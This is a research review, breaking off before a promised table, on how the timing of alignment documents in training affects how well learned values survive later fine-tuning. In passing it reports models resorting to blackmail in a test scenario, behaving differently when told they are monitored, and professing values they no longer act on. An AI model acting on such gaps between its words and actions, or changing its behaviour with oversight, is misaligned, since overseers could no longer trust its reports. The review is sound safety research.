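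Both models given reflections in midtraining were better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests) than the model given them only from the beginning. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure strengthens the refusals a model learns in post-training, and they cite Bergsma and colleagues' work on recency as a possible explanation. So the recency effect may hold for refusing harmful requests but not for choosing between values.

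The value advantage was also harder to remove. Minder and colleagues trained the finished models on 60,000 examples about chemistry. Scores for values fell in every model, but those that had started early kept their lead. Resistance to jailbreaks fell sharply in all of them, and the success rate of one set of attacks rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples restored both the value scores and the resistance to jailbreaks. In a separate test, they disabled the internal signal that produces refusals. The models that had started early again kept their lead on values but lost their resistance to jailbreaks.

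This is better evidence for early placement than the comparison in *Alignment Pretraining*, since the amount of data was equal, but some differences other than timing remain:

- The late reflections came while the learning rate was falling. If the rate was constant until the cooldown and then fell linearly to zero, they had roughly half the summed learning rate of reflections spread over the run.
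- In midtraining, the model learned only from the reflections and not from the documents around them, which it had already trained on. In a smaller experiment with reflections from the beginning, removing the loss on harmful documents brought constitution-following down almost to the level of a model with no reflections. The late model's weak results could partly have the same cause.
- The late reflections were packed into a much shorter period, which leaves less time between similar examples.

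An experimenter could check these explanations by raising the learning rate before the late reflections and letting the model learn from the surrounding documents too.

The advantage of placing the data early also depended on post-training. When Minder and colleagues replaced the matching fine-tuning data with ordinary answers to the same prompts, the advantage on moral dilemmas did not appear. They use the term "persona binding" for the link between the values in pretraining and the assistant's identity. A developer who puts documents about values early in pretraining but uses unrelated post-training may see little benefit.

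Small experiments may miss the effect. With 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, starting early improved results on the dilemmas by about 4 points over midtraining alone, compared with 19 at the larger size. Minder and colleagues infer that the advantage grows with the amount of pretraining. That is plausible, but they tested only two scales, which differ in both model size and amount of data. They also cite Sam and colleagues (2026) as finding that earlier safety interventions produce more robust models.

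The two studies' results may be compatible, because the studies trained and tested their models differently. Tice and colleagues raised the learning rate again for their late documents, which described AI systems in situations like those in the test. Minder and colleagues' reflections commented on ordinary web pages, and their test dilemmas were less like anything in training. Late data may be enough to teach a model what to do in familiar situations, while a preference that carries over to unfamiliar ones may need more training time or larger weight updates.

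### Late documents in a much larger model

Late placement had more encouraging results in a study that Desiree Cho led on a model with 120 billion weights. The University of Oxford announced the study in *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety*. Cho and colleagues wrote a corpus of 394 million tokens based on the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. In midtraining, they mixed documents from the corpus evenly with high-quality pretraining data, and they trained a control model on the pretraining data alone. They tested the models after midtraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and after further fine-tuning on grade-school math.

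At all three points, the models trained on constitutional documents did better on safety questions, including new ones unlike those in training. In a scenario designed to elicit blackmail, they resorted to it less often than the control, by 18.5, 18.7 and 17.5 percentage points. The gap barely changed, although supervised fine-tuning made every model more likely to blackmail.

Three other gains disappeared after supervised fine-tuning. Right after midtraining, the behavior of models trained on constitutional documents depended less on whether they were told that someone was monitoring them. These models also held up better when a user pressed them over two turns, and resolved conflicts between values better. Cho and colleagues suggest that the documents gave the model lasting defaults but did not teach it to resist pressure within a conversation. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026)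 also describes the evidence for lasting effects as mixed.

Cho and colleagues placed all their constitutional documents late in training, so their study shows that late documents can have lasting effects but not that they work better than early ones. The order in which the model saw different groups of values within midtraining made little lasting difference. The study also used far less post-training than the largest open projects, and no model received the same content in post-training instead.

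### A small amount of data after post-training

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, added their documents even later, after post-training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 2,500 synthetic documents that link AI assistants with compassion for animals. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. A language model graded both models' answers to 26 questions about animal welfare.

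The model trained on documents scored 76.8 percent, against 40.4 percent for the one trained on questions and answers. After 2,500 unrelated instruction examples, the scores were 47.9 and 41.7 percent. After 5,000, they were 52.2 and 51.7 percent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Most of the documents' advantage disappeared within the first 2,500 examples. The rest disappeared over the next 2,500, when both scores rose but the question-and-answer model's rose faster. That improvement is odd, since the new examples had nothing to do with animals.

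The comparison favors the documents at the start, because they gave the model about 27 times as many tokens. Some of their effect may also have lasted. In a separate experiment, a model trained on animal-welfare documents showed more compassion toward humans than one trained on documents about urban density, and the difference was still significant after instruction tuning.

Tice and colleagues found more persistence than Brazilek and Tidmarsh, who suggest that training order explains the difference because their own documents came after instruction tuning. Order can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary supervised fine-tuning still greatly reduced compassion scores in another Brazilek and Tidmarsh experiment that started from the base model. The amount of data may matter more. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents contained about 5 million tokens, a hundredth of what Tice and colleagues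 used in each late placement.

They also cite Tice and colleagues as finding that placing the documents near the end of training is "somewhat less effective". In base models it was more effective, with misaligned choices 0.9 percent of the time for the latest placement and 9.2 percent for documents throughout training. In post-trained models it was slightly less effective, at 15.2 percent for the latest placement and 13.2 percent for documents throughout, but that difference comes from single runs, and the late model saw only an eleventh as many synthetic tokens.

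### Using both placements

A developer who controls the whole run can include this data both early and late. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, the model trained on the reflections both from the beginning and in midtraining shared the early model's advantage on values and the late model's resistance to jailbreaks. But its training data included every reflection twice, so repetition may explain some of its success.

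Late placement is much cheaper to try than including the documents throughout training. Tice and colleagues estimate that each full run cost about $35,000, while the final stage needed only 1 billion more tokens of training on a finished base model. Late placement also reduced general ability slightly less. The average score on seven benchmarks after post-training was 0.49 for the baseline, 0.47 for both late placements and 0.45 when the documents were included throughout, although differences between runs could account for some of the gaps.

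A developer who already has a base model could therefore reasonably start by testing a short training stage that raises the learning rate again and uses a high concentration of these documents. Testing whether earlier placement works better would require a run with the same 500 million tokens near the start of pretraining. Preferably, another run would place about 190 million tokens there, so that the learning rate summed over the early documents matches the sum over the late ones.

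## Testing whether a disposition learned late is shallow

A short late stage of training can change how a model behaves, but post-training often undoes part of the change. Researchers call learning of this kind shallow, a word that can refer to any of four properties:

- Unrelated further training wears the disposition away.
- A few contrary examples reverse it.
- It doesn't extend to cases that no example demonstrated.
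- The model still professes a value but no longer acts on it.

Developers should measure these properties separately, because a disposition can have some without the others. For example, a disposition that persists through training on millions of tokens of chemistry questions may still disappear after a hundred examples of the opposite behavior.

### A test for each property

All four tests need a matched control model, trained on ordinary text in place of the documents about conduct. If p is the rate of the desired behavior in the model trained on those documents and q is the rate in the control, the effect of the documents in log-odds is

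effect = log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q))

As with Tice and colleagues' models, the retained share is the effect after further training divided by the effect before it.

To measure wear, an experimenter continues training both models on data unrelated to the disposition and calculates the retained share at several points. A single measurement can mislead because models forget facts quickly at first and then slowly, and they may lose dispositions in the same way. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that the examples that most weaken alignment are those whose training targets differ most from the aligned model's predictions. Training on text that the model already predicts well is therefore a weak test of whether the disposition lasts.

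To test how easily the disposition can be reversed, the experimenter fine-tunes several copies of each model on neutral data mixed with contrary examples. The number of contrary examples differs between copies, such as 0, 16, 64 and 256, and the experimenter finds the number that halves the effect. The experimenter has to fine-tune the control on the same examples, because they would change any model's behavior.

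To test whether a disposition extends beyond the cases demonstrated in post-training, the experimenter must demonstrate only some of a set of rules or situations, then test the model on the rest. If the earlier documents contained worked examples of the remaining cases, a second version of the experiment should leave those examples out.

The last test compares the model's stated values with its actions. The experimenter asks the model what it values, then, without mentioning that value, gives it tasks in which acting on it means giving something up. Increasing the sacrifice in steps shows how much the model will give up for the value.

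### Reversal by 164 examples

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* reports experiments on most of these properties, in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can either pick the cheapest crew or follow a charter, whose seven clauses set out which crews qualify and whose turn comes next. The researchers trained finished base models on an even mix of ordinary pretraining data and documents about clerks who follow the charter. The control models were trained on only the ordinary data. All the models then went through 100 million tokens of instruction tuning and 8,192 example assignments.

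In the basic version, the crew the charter required was also the cheapest in every example, so the examples fit either motive. In another version, the researchers replaced 164 examples, or 2 percent, with ones in which the clerk chose a cheaper crew over the one the charter required. They then tested the models on assignments where the two motives conflict. The table shows how often each model followed the charter, and the retained share is calculated from these rates.

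| Model and amount of midtraining | Neutral examples only | With 164 contrary examples | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, 190 million tokens | 90% | 13% | 38% |
| Its control | 37% | 5% | |
| Gemma 3 27B, 190 million tokens | 75% | 5% | None |
| Its control | 43% | 10% | |
| Gemma 3 12B, 50 million tokens | 65% | 9% | 7% |
| Its control | 22% | 8% | |

Increasing midtraining to 1 billion tokens hardly helped. GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion weights, still followed the charter only 17 percent of the time after the contrary examples, compared with 89 percent after neutral ones.

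The controls' rates also fell, so part of the drop from 90 to 13 percent is unrelated to midtraining. GLM-4.5-Air's advantage over its control shrank from 53 percentage points to 8, but more than a third of the advantage remained when measured in log-odds. These estimates of how much remained are imprecise because the researchers trained most versions only once.

The contrary examples were stronger evidence than their 2 percent share suggests. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well, so these 164 were the only evidence in the fine-tuning set about which motive should take priority, and all of them favored the same one. They also had the same format as the test, unlike the midtraining documents. But balanced evidence weakened the disposition too. When 10 percent of the examples favored the charter and another 10 percent favored the cheapest crew, most of midtraining's effect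 on GLM-4.5-Air disappeared.

A disposition toward profit was more persistent. The researchers trained another copy of GLM-4.5-Air on documents about clerks who maximize profit. It chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time after neutral examples and 46 percent after a set with 164 examples favoring the charter. The control chose the cheapest crew 9 percent of the time after the same set. The full results show that the profit-trained model still chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's, by 46 to 38 percent, although the paper describes the preference as reversed in both directions. Profit-seeking may have had more support from ordinary pretraining, since the control also leaned toward the cheapest crew after neutral examples. If so, a late disposition is harder to reverse when it agrees with what the model learned earlier.

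### Rules that fine-tuning does not demonstrate

In the test of extension, every fine-tuning example followed the charter, but two of its seven clauses never decided an assignment. One of the two excludes crews that have already completed three voyages that week. Both the midtrained models and the controls learned the other five clauses almost perfectly from the examples. On assignments where one of the two clauses did decide the answer, midtraining raised the rate of correct choices from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in Gemma 3 27B.

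The midtraining documents that produced these gains included worked examples of the two clauses. When the researchers replaced those examples with general descriptions of the same length, the gains shrank in both models. In a separate experiment with neutral fine-tuning, midtraining raised Gemma 3 12B's overall charter-following from 22 to 65 percent when the documents included worked examples, but only to 37 percent when the researchers removed worked examples of every clause. Much of what looks like learning from principles may therefore be learning from demonstrations in the documents.

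The researchers also invented a version of Python with eight unusual rules and described all eight in midtraining. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated only four, and the models' use of the other four declined during fine-tuning at every model size. Since the example programs never used those four rules, the models may have learned that programs in this language don't need them. A developer who demonstrates only part of a constitution could have the same problem if the examples include situations where the rest could be applied but isn't.

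In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested whether midtraining can limit how far a bad habit spreads. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents describing a context, marked by an invented token, in which AI systems may behave badly. After ordinary instruction tuning, they fine-tuned the model on harmful advice given in that context, then tested it outside that context. It behaved badly on 17 percent of broad tests, compared with 41 percent for a model that had the same system prompts but was not trained on the documents.

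The midtrained association had survived about 258 million tokens of instruction tuning, so it wasn't shallow in the sense of wearing away quickly. But the result did not hold reliably for related models with 30 billion and 550 billion weights. Prompts resembling those from the harmful fine-tuning also brought back some of the bad behavior, even without the token. Tests of extension should therefore include cases both near the boundary of what the model has learned and far from it.

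### Professed values and actual choices

After the 164 contrary examples, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 13 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the model given only neutral examples. Yet it still talked about the charter as before. The researchers asked it multiple-choice questions about each clause, how it would choose a crew, and whether it would favor rules over profit in other settings, and its answers closely matched the other model's. An evaluation based on conversation would have found almost no difference between them.

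The researchers also varied the price of the charter's crew, which on average cost about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew. After neutral fine-tuning, the midtrained model kept choosing the charter's crew even as the price rose. After fine-tuning on the contrary examples, it chose that crew much less often as the price rose.

A gap between words and actions also appeared under reinforcement learning. The researchers midtrained a Gemma 4 base model with 26 billion weights and added the resulting change in weights to the public instruction-tuned version. They report that the midtrained model's advantage over the control in following the charter was 34 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 8 percent after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. (Their full results suggest a gap of only 20 points after supervised fine-tuning.) Both models chose the cheapest crew more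 often after reinforcement learning. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the midtrained one had a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one afterward. It sometimes quoted phrases from the charter and then chose the cheapest crew.

The reward in this training favored neither motive, because both led to the same answer. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened whichever method found that answer more reliably, and adding up prices may be easier than applying seven clauses in order. In that case, midtrained values would be most at risk where a simpler strategy earns the same reward.

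### Why these results don't settle the question of timing

The experiments show that one kind of late training can be shallow, but not that lateness is the cause, because none of the models in the stress test saw the charter documents early in pretraining. The researchers compared adding documents before instruction tuning with adding them after 90 percent of it, but the base model had already finished pretraining in both cases. A model that had seen the same documents in its first billion tokens might also have fallen to 13 percent or lower.

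### Early exposure and later forgetting

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) varied when models first trained on a given dataset. Their main models had 135 million weights and were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens of web text. In one set of experiments, the models then trained on text about music until their loss on held-out music text stopped improving, and then on 200 million tokens about chemistry. The models differed in how much of the music text was also in their pretraining data, from none to one full pass.

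All the models had nearly the same loss on music after the music stage, but after the chemistry stage, those that had seen more music in pretraining had a lower loss on music. Two models can therefore perform equally well right after they learn something and still forget it at different rates. A developer who compares early and late placement only at the end of post-training could miss this difference.

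In that experiment, the models with early exposure also saw more music text overall, which might explain their advantage. Feng and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which every model saw the music text exactly once, split in different proportions between pretraining and the later music stage. Models that saw more of it in pretraining had a higher loss on music right after the music stage but a lower one after the chemistry stage, which is stronger evidence that early exposure improves retention.

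The best split is less certain. Feng and colleagues conclude that it lies between the two extremes, but they also say that retention improves consistently as more of the text moves to pretraining, which would favor putting all of it there.

Early exposure also improved the trade-off between remembering the old data and learning the new across many hyperparameter settings, in four combinations of datasets. In two of these, the old data was instruction data, which is closer to a model's behavior than music is. Models with 1 billion weights showed a similar pattern. In the small models, mixing 1 percent ordinary web text into the middle stage reduced forgetting further, as did dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

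*Mix Early, Forget Less* reports the same benefit from making relevant data a few percent of the pretraining mixture. Its abstract closely resembles Feng and colleagues' work, so it probably describes a version of the same study and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Datology AI also recommends adding specialized data to pretraining as early as possible, but it measured how much general knowledge models forgot during fine-tuning on that data.

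### How early exposure could protect what a model learns

Feng and colleagues explain their results with a simplified network of two linear layers. Some of its features are shared across many kinds of data, while others are used only for the target data. If a model is trained on the target data only after pretraining, it adapts by changing shared features, and later fine-tuning changes them again. If it is trained on the target data earlier, it can develop features used only for that data. Later fine-tuning on other data doesn't activate those features, so they stay unchanged.

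A version with one feature shows why timing could matter. Let the feature's strength be the product of two weights, a and b, with a target of 1, and let α be the share of target data in training. Gradient descent then changes the weights at the rates

da/dt = α · b · (1 − ab)

db/dt = α · a · (1 − ab)

If both weights are zero, neither can ever change. If they are equal and very small, their product grows roughly in proportion to e^(2αt).

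Suppose the product starts at one millionth. Five units of post-training on target data alone raise it only to 0.02. If the model first spends 100 units of pretraining on a mixture with 5 percent target data, the product reaches 0.02 before post-training starts, and the same five units then raise it to 0.998. But ten units of post-training alone would also have raised it to 0.998, so in this example the result depends on the total amount of target data, regardless of the order.

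Order matters in Feng and colleagues' theory because the feature is absent when post-training starts, and so it stays absent. Something similar might happen in a real network if weight decay shrinks an unused feature almost to zero during a long pretraining run. The theory seems to fit a narrow subject like music better than a disposition. A tendency to admit mistakes has to work in conversations on any subject, so it probably relies on many features that later fine-tuning also uses.

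### Starting safety data at different points

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when safety data entered the pretraining of models with 1.7 billion weights, each trained on 600 billion tokens. The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the risks, and conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. Some models also trained on harmful text with a warning marker inserted at random points. The safety data entered at the start of pretraining, after 20 percent or after 60 percent, and continued to the end. The models trained only on safe text before the safety data was added, and a comparison model trained only on safe text throughout.

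Under ordinary sampling, models that started seeing safety data 20 or 60 percent of the way through pretraining gave the fewest harmful answers, both before and after instruction tuning. After further training on grade-school math, the models that started at 20 percent did best.

The order changed under a decoding method that generates several candidate answers and discards those most likely to lead to the warning marker. Starting at the beginning then worked best at all three stages. Sam and colleagues suggest that the method depends on a reliable link between the marker and harmful content, which longer training strengthens. Early starts also made it easier to distinguish safe from harmful text using the model's internal activations. Against automated attacks tailored to each model, however, starting at 20 or 60 percent worked better with this method, and timing made no noticeable difference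 under ordinary sampling.

Minder et al. and Feng et al. cite this work as showing that earlier interventions are more effective. Its results support that claim for some measures, but not for ordinary sampling.

The experiment also doesn't compare early with late data. Every model that received safety data was still receiving it at the end of pretraining, so the models differ in how much they saw before that. Starting at the beginning gave a model two and a half times as much safety data as starting at 60 percent. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but argue that timing must matter too because more safety data did not always make models safer. That doesn't follow, since safety could peak at a certain amount of data regardless of timing. To separate the two explanations, one could compare a model that saw safety data only in the first 40 percent of training with one that saw the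 same amount only in the last 40 percent.

### Reversion to pretraining behavior

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that aligned models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of desired behavior, such as safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples started out better but got worse faster, and they ended up worse than models trained on fewer. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models had come close to their pretraining behavior. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

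Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing all its training data at once. When further training disturbs the model, the change in how well it fits each dataset is inversely proportional to that dataset's size:

change in fit ∝ 1 / size of dataset

They compare this to two springs in series, where the weaker one stretches more. If a model were trained on 500 billion tokens of pretraining data and 500 million tokens about conduct, its fit to the conduct documents would change 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

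This formula includes the size of a dataset but not when the model trains on it. If the formula is right, a small set of late documents is fragile because it is small, and moving it to the start of pretraining wouldn't help. Feng and colleagues' experiment with a fixed amount of music text suggests otherwise, at least for knowledge of a subject.

Another experiment by Ji and colleagues is harder to interpret. They saved models at successive points in fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers and later versions on earlier versions' answers. The loss was lower when later versions were trained on earlier answers, which they take as a sign that models resist alignment. But the loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, and the earlier versions may have written more predictable text. All of this work concerns alignment through fine-tuning, and Ji and colleagues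 say they have not tested elasticity systematically across pretraining and alignment.

### Whether post-training benefits most from recency

If late pretraining data shapes a model more than early data because less training follows it, then post-training should shape the model even more, because it comes last.

The argument is a good reason not to rely on pretraining documents alone, but it doesn't favor placing them early. Early documents are followed by the same post-training as late ones, plus the rest of pretraining. If their effects still last longer, something other than recency must be protecting them, such as specialized features or later data that reinforces them.

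The stress test also shows that later training doesn't always override what came before. Before the 8,192 neutral examples, the midtrained GLM-4.5-Air and its control both chose the charter's crew about twice as often as the cheapest one, though the researchers could not parse many of their answers. Afterward, the midtrained model chose the charter's crew 13 times as often as the cheapest, while the control chose the cheapest crew more often. The same later training moved the two models in opposite directions, so the midtraining documents seem to have determined what the models learned from it.

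In supervised fine-tuning, neutral examples brought out the midtrained motive, while conflicting ones largely overrode it. Reinforcement learning weakened it even though the reward favored neither motive. The kind of later training therefore matters, as well as when it happens. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) reaches a similar view from earlier studies of continued training. Some of those studies found substantial forgetting, while others found that prior knowledge survived well. Tice and colleagues' results are also mixed, since post-training removed a larger share of the effect of late documents, but much of it remained.

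A developer should look for conflicts between late documents and post-training data before considering how many steps separate them. They could start by counting the post-training examples that favor each side of a value, which would have given 164 to 0 in the stress test.

### An experiment that could separate timing from amount

To test whether learning a disposition late makes it shallow, an experimenter could put the same documents early in one run, late in another, and split them evenly between early and late in a third. Suppose the model has 1 billion weights and trains on 100 billion tokens, with a constant learning rate until a cooldown over the last 10 percent of training. The documents are about admitting mistakes, total 400 million tokens, and make up half of the data in the stretches where they appear.

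| Version | Documents about admitting mistakes |
|---|---|
| Early | 400 million tokens, starting at 10 billion |
| Late | 400 million tokens, ending at 90 billion, just before the cooldown |
| Split | 200 million tokens at each point |
| Control | None, with documents of the same format about another subject at both points |

All three placements then have the same concentration and the same summed learning rate. Every run should also end pretraining at the same learning rate, because the final rate can affect how much a model forgets later.

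The early and late models need to match in both the amount of data and their behavior before further training. A single run per placement can't ensure this, because the early model will probably have forgotten more by the end of pretraining. For each placement, the experimenter can instead train separate models on 100, 200 and 400 million tokens of the documents, give every model the same instruction tuning, and measure how often each one admits mistakes. The experimenter can then compare early and late models that saw the same amount of data, and separately compare those that admit mistakes equally often.

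The numbers in this example are invented:

| Version | After instruction tuning | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Early, 400 million tokens | 60% | 50% |
| Late, 200 million tokens | 60% | 35% |
| Late, 400 million tokens | 70% | 42% |

The early model keeps more of the behavior than a late model that started at the same level, and more than a late model that saw the same amount of data. If it kept more only in the first comparison, its additional documents could explain the result. If both late models kept as much as the early one, lateness would not be the cause.

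The tests above should use separate branches of further training, and every model in a branch should get the same data in the same order at the same learning rates. In one branch, the models train on unrelated text. In the others, they train on increasing numbers of contrary examples. Before and after each branch, the experimenter should test each model in situations that its training did not demonstrate and compare what it says about admitting mistakes with what it does.

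Testing three placements at three amounts of data, with three runs of each combination and three control runs, would take 30 runs. These would use about 80 percent of the compute of one full run in Tice and colleagues' study. If the rate of admitting mistakes varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, a 10-point difference between two placements would be about 2.4 standard errors.

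Small models might not show the effect. In the stress test, midtraining never changed the behavior of a model with 4 billion weights, and Minder and colleagues found a much larger advantage for early placement in their larger models. The behavior should therefore be simple enough for a small model to learn. If small models show no difference between early and late placement, the experimenter should repeat the four versions at a larger size before concluding that timing doesn't matter. At the size Tice and colleagues used, one run of each version would cost about $140,000.

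## Choosing the final learning rate with later fine-tuning in view

How long a disposition lasts may depend on the state of the whole model at the end of pretraining, as well as on when the model saw the relevant documents. Several recent studies suggest that a full cooldown makes everything in a model easier to overwrite, regardless of when the model learned it. If so, a developer might want to end pretraining with a milder cooldown than the one that gives the best base model.

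### Why a low learning rate might make a model fragile

A model's sharpness is how fast its loss rises when its weights are nudged. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use it to estimate how much a model forgets in fine-tuning. At the end of pretraining, the slope of the pretraining loss is close to zero, so moving the weights a short distance raises that loss by about

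forgetting ≈ ½ · (distance moved)² · (curvature in the direction moved)

If fine-tuning raises one model's pretraining loss by 0.05, the same change in weights would raise the loss by 0.10 in a model with twice the curvature in that direction. When Watts and colleagues compared the formula with real fine-tuning runs, it usually overestimated the increase in loss, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a forecast.

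The learning rate limits how sharp a region training can stay in. Take a single weight at distance w from the minimum of a loss with curvature h. One step of plain gradient descent changes the distance to (1 − ηh) · w. If ηh is greater than 2, every step overshoots by more than it corrects, and the weight moves further and further away. Training can therefore stay only where

h < 2/η

Lowering the rate to 10 percent of its peak raises this limit on sharpness tenfold, and lowering it to zero removes the limit. In plain gradient descent, networks tend to drift into sharper regions until they reach the limit and then hover around it, which researchers call the edge of stability. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, note that no one has definitively proved that language models behave this way, since they train with noisy batches and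 adaptive optimizers. The river-valley account similarly predicts that a falling rate lets the weights settle between steeper sides.

The proposed chain is therefore that a cooldown lets the weights settle in a sharper region, where the same fine-tuning step does more damage.

### Catastrophic overtraining

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in OLMo-1B's pretraining. The base model kept improving as it trained on more tokens, but after instruction tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower on instruction following than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent lower on standard benchmarks. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in OLMo models with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but those models had seen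 far fewer tokens per weight.

The later OLMo-1B checkpoints also had a lower learning rate, which could have caused the decline. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the rate to zero in every run. The models trained for longer were still more sensitive, both to random noise in their weights and to fine-tuning at a fixed rate. Whether a run ends with a decay therefore can't be the whole explanation, but decay could still contribute, because a longer run also spends more steps at low rates.

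Rofin and colleagues argue that the decay drives overtraining. They measured sharpness in five language models by adding a little random noise to the weights and checking how much the predictions changed. In the two models trained with WSD, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, sharpness was flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply during the cooldown. They then fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of pretraining for 500 steps each. Forgetting, measured as the drop in accuracy on six general benchmarks, was greater in later checkpoints, and in SmolLM3 it jumped when the cooldown began. If SmolLM3's developers also changed the data at that point, as many developers do, the new data may have contributed to the jump.

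To test whether decay causes sharpness, Rofin and colleagues took a SmolLM3 checkpoint from late in pretraining and trained it for another 2,000 steps in two ways. One run kept the learning rate at 2 × 10⁻⁴ throughout. The other held it at that value for 1,000 steps and then lowered it linearly to zero. They expected sharpness to rise only in the second run, but it was similar in both and may have fallen slightly.

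They suggest two reasons: they had replaced SmolLM3's data mixture with a different web dataset, and 2,000 steps may be too few to track sharpness reliably. The second is plausible because a lower rate makes sharper regions possible but does not guarantee them, and a model may need many steps to reach one. Still, their only direct test of the first link in the chain failed, and they acknowledge that they cannot claim causality.

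Better evidence for that link comes from Yano and colleagues, who trained models on the same data with different schedules. Models whose rate had decayed ended up in regions about two to three times as sharp as models whose rate had stayed constant. (They measured curvature summed over all directions, which may differ from the curvature in the direction that fine-tuning takes.)

### Shortening the cooldown

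Watts and colleagues tested whether the length of the cooldown affects forgetting. They trained models with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens using WSD, lowering the learning rate to 10 percent of its peak over different fractions of the run. They then fine-tuned each model on up to 10 million tokens of code at many different learning rates. They recorded the loss on both code and pretraining text for every result, so they could compare how much models forgot after learning the same amount. Otherwise, a model might forget less only because it had learned less.

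A cooldown over 20 percent of training gave the best base model, but the best trade-off between learning and forgetting came from a cooldown over 5 percent, the shortest tested. Raising the peak learning rate also improved the trade-off, even where it made the base model worse. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, WSD gave a better trade-off than cosine decay.

These runs used 3,200 tokens per parameter, almost four times as many as Olmo 3's smaller model. Since overtraining gets worse with more tokens, the benefit of a short cooldown may be smaller in typical runs.

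Shortening the cooldown also changes how much each part of training contributes to the final weights. In the example run of 100,000 steps, a linear cooldown to zero over the last 5 percent instead of the last 10 percent raises the last tenth's share from 14 to 20 percent. Earlier documents lose some influence. An update made just before the last fifth of training keeps 74 percent of its coefficient under a 20 percent cooldown but only 59 percent under a 5 percent cooldown.

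### Reducing sharpness during the cooldown

Another option is to keep the full cooldown but change the optimizer. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favors regions where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Because SAM roughly doubles the compute per step, Watts and colleagues propose using it only in the cooldown, which adds about 10 percent to the total compute of a run with a 10 percent cooldown.

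They tested this on OLMo-2-1B, already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They ran its 50-billion-token midtraining stage twice, once with AdamW and once with SAM, and then fine-tuned both models to the same loss on each of several datasets. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model scored slightly lower on the benchmarks, at 42.9 against 43.2. The drop in benchmark performance after fine-tuning was 31 percent smaller with SAM for one set of math problems, 22 percent smaller for another and 35 percent smaller for instruction data. SAM did not reduce forgetting for music text. SAM also reduced the damage from quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) by 40 percent.

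A developer worried about forgetting may do better with this than with a very short cooldown, because the base model loses so little performance. But the evidence at this size comes from one midtraining run per optimizer, and Watts and colleagues did not test preference training or reinforcement learning.

### Leaving out the cooldown

Yano and colleagues went further and kept the learning rate constant to the end of pretraining. They tried a wide range of fine-tuning rates for each model and used the best one. The table compares the constant-rate models with the best result from any decaying schedule, chosen separately for each column. The last column averages tests of instruction following, knowledge and truthfulness. For runs with midtraining, the average also includes reasoning and reading tests.

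| Model and training | Held-out loss | Benchmarks before fine-tuning | Benchmarks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion weights | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, with midtraining | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion, with midtraining | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens, with midtraining | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

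The constant-rate model was worse before fine-tuning and better after it in all six comparisons. Several of the differences are small enough to be noise. But each comparison used the best decaying schedule, which favors decay, so the consistent direction of the differences is fairly convincing.

The runs with midtraining include a cleaner comparison. At each model size, two runs used a constant learning rate in pretraining, and only one of them had a decay in midtraining. Leaving out the decay raised the score after fine-tuning by 0.8 points at the smaller size and 2.5 points at the larger one.

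Yano and colleagues attribute the advantage to lower sharpness. Across the seven schedules they tried with the smaller model, sharpness had a correlation of −0.71 with the score after fine-tuning, but seven points are too few to confirm the explanation. Fine-tuning may also partly replace the missing cooldown, since training at a much lower rate would remove the noise that a constant rate leaves in the weights. That would explain why a constant-rate model can match a decayed one after fine-tuning, but not why it does better.

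### When the same fine-tuning recipe has different effects

*Experiment 950*, from Marin, an open project that develops language models, seems to contradict this result. Marin's 8-billion-weight model, trained with WSD, followed instructions poorly after a fine-tuning recipe that had worked for OLMo and Llama 3. To find out why, the researchers trained three models with 1.4 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens each and fine-tuned them all the same way. The table shows their average scores over four runs on AlpacaEval, an automated test of instruction following.

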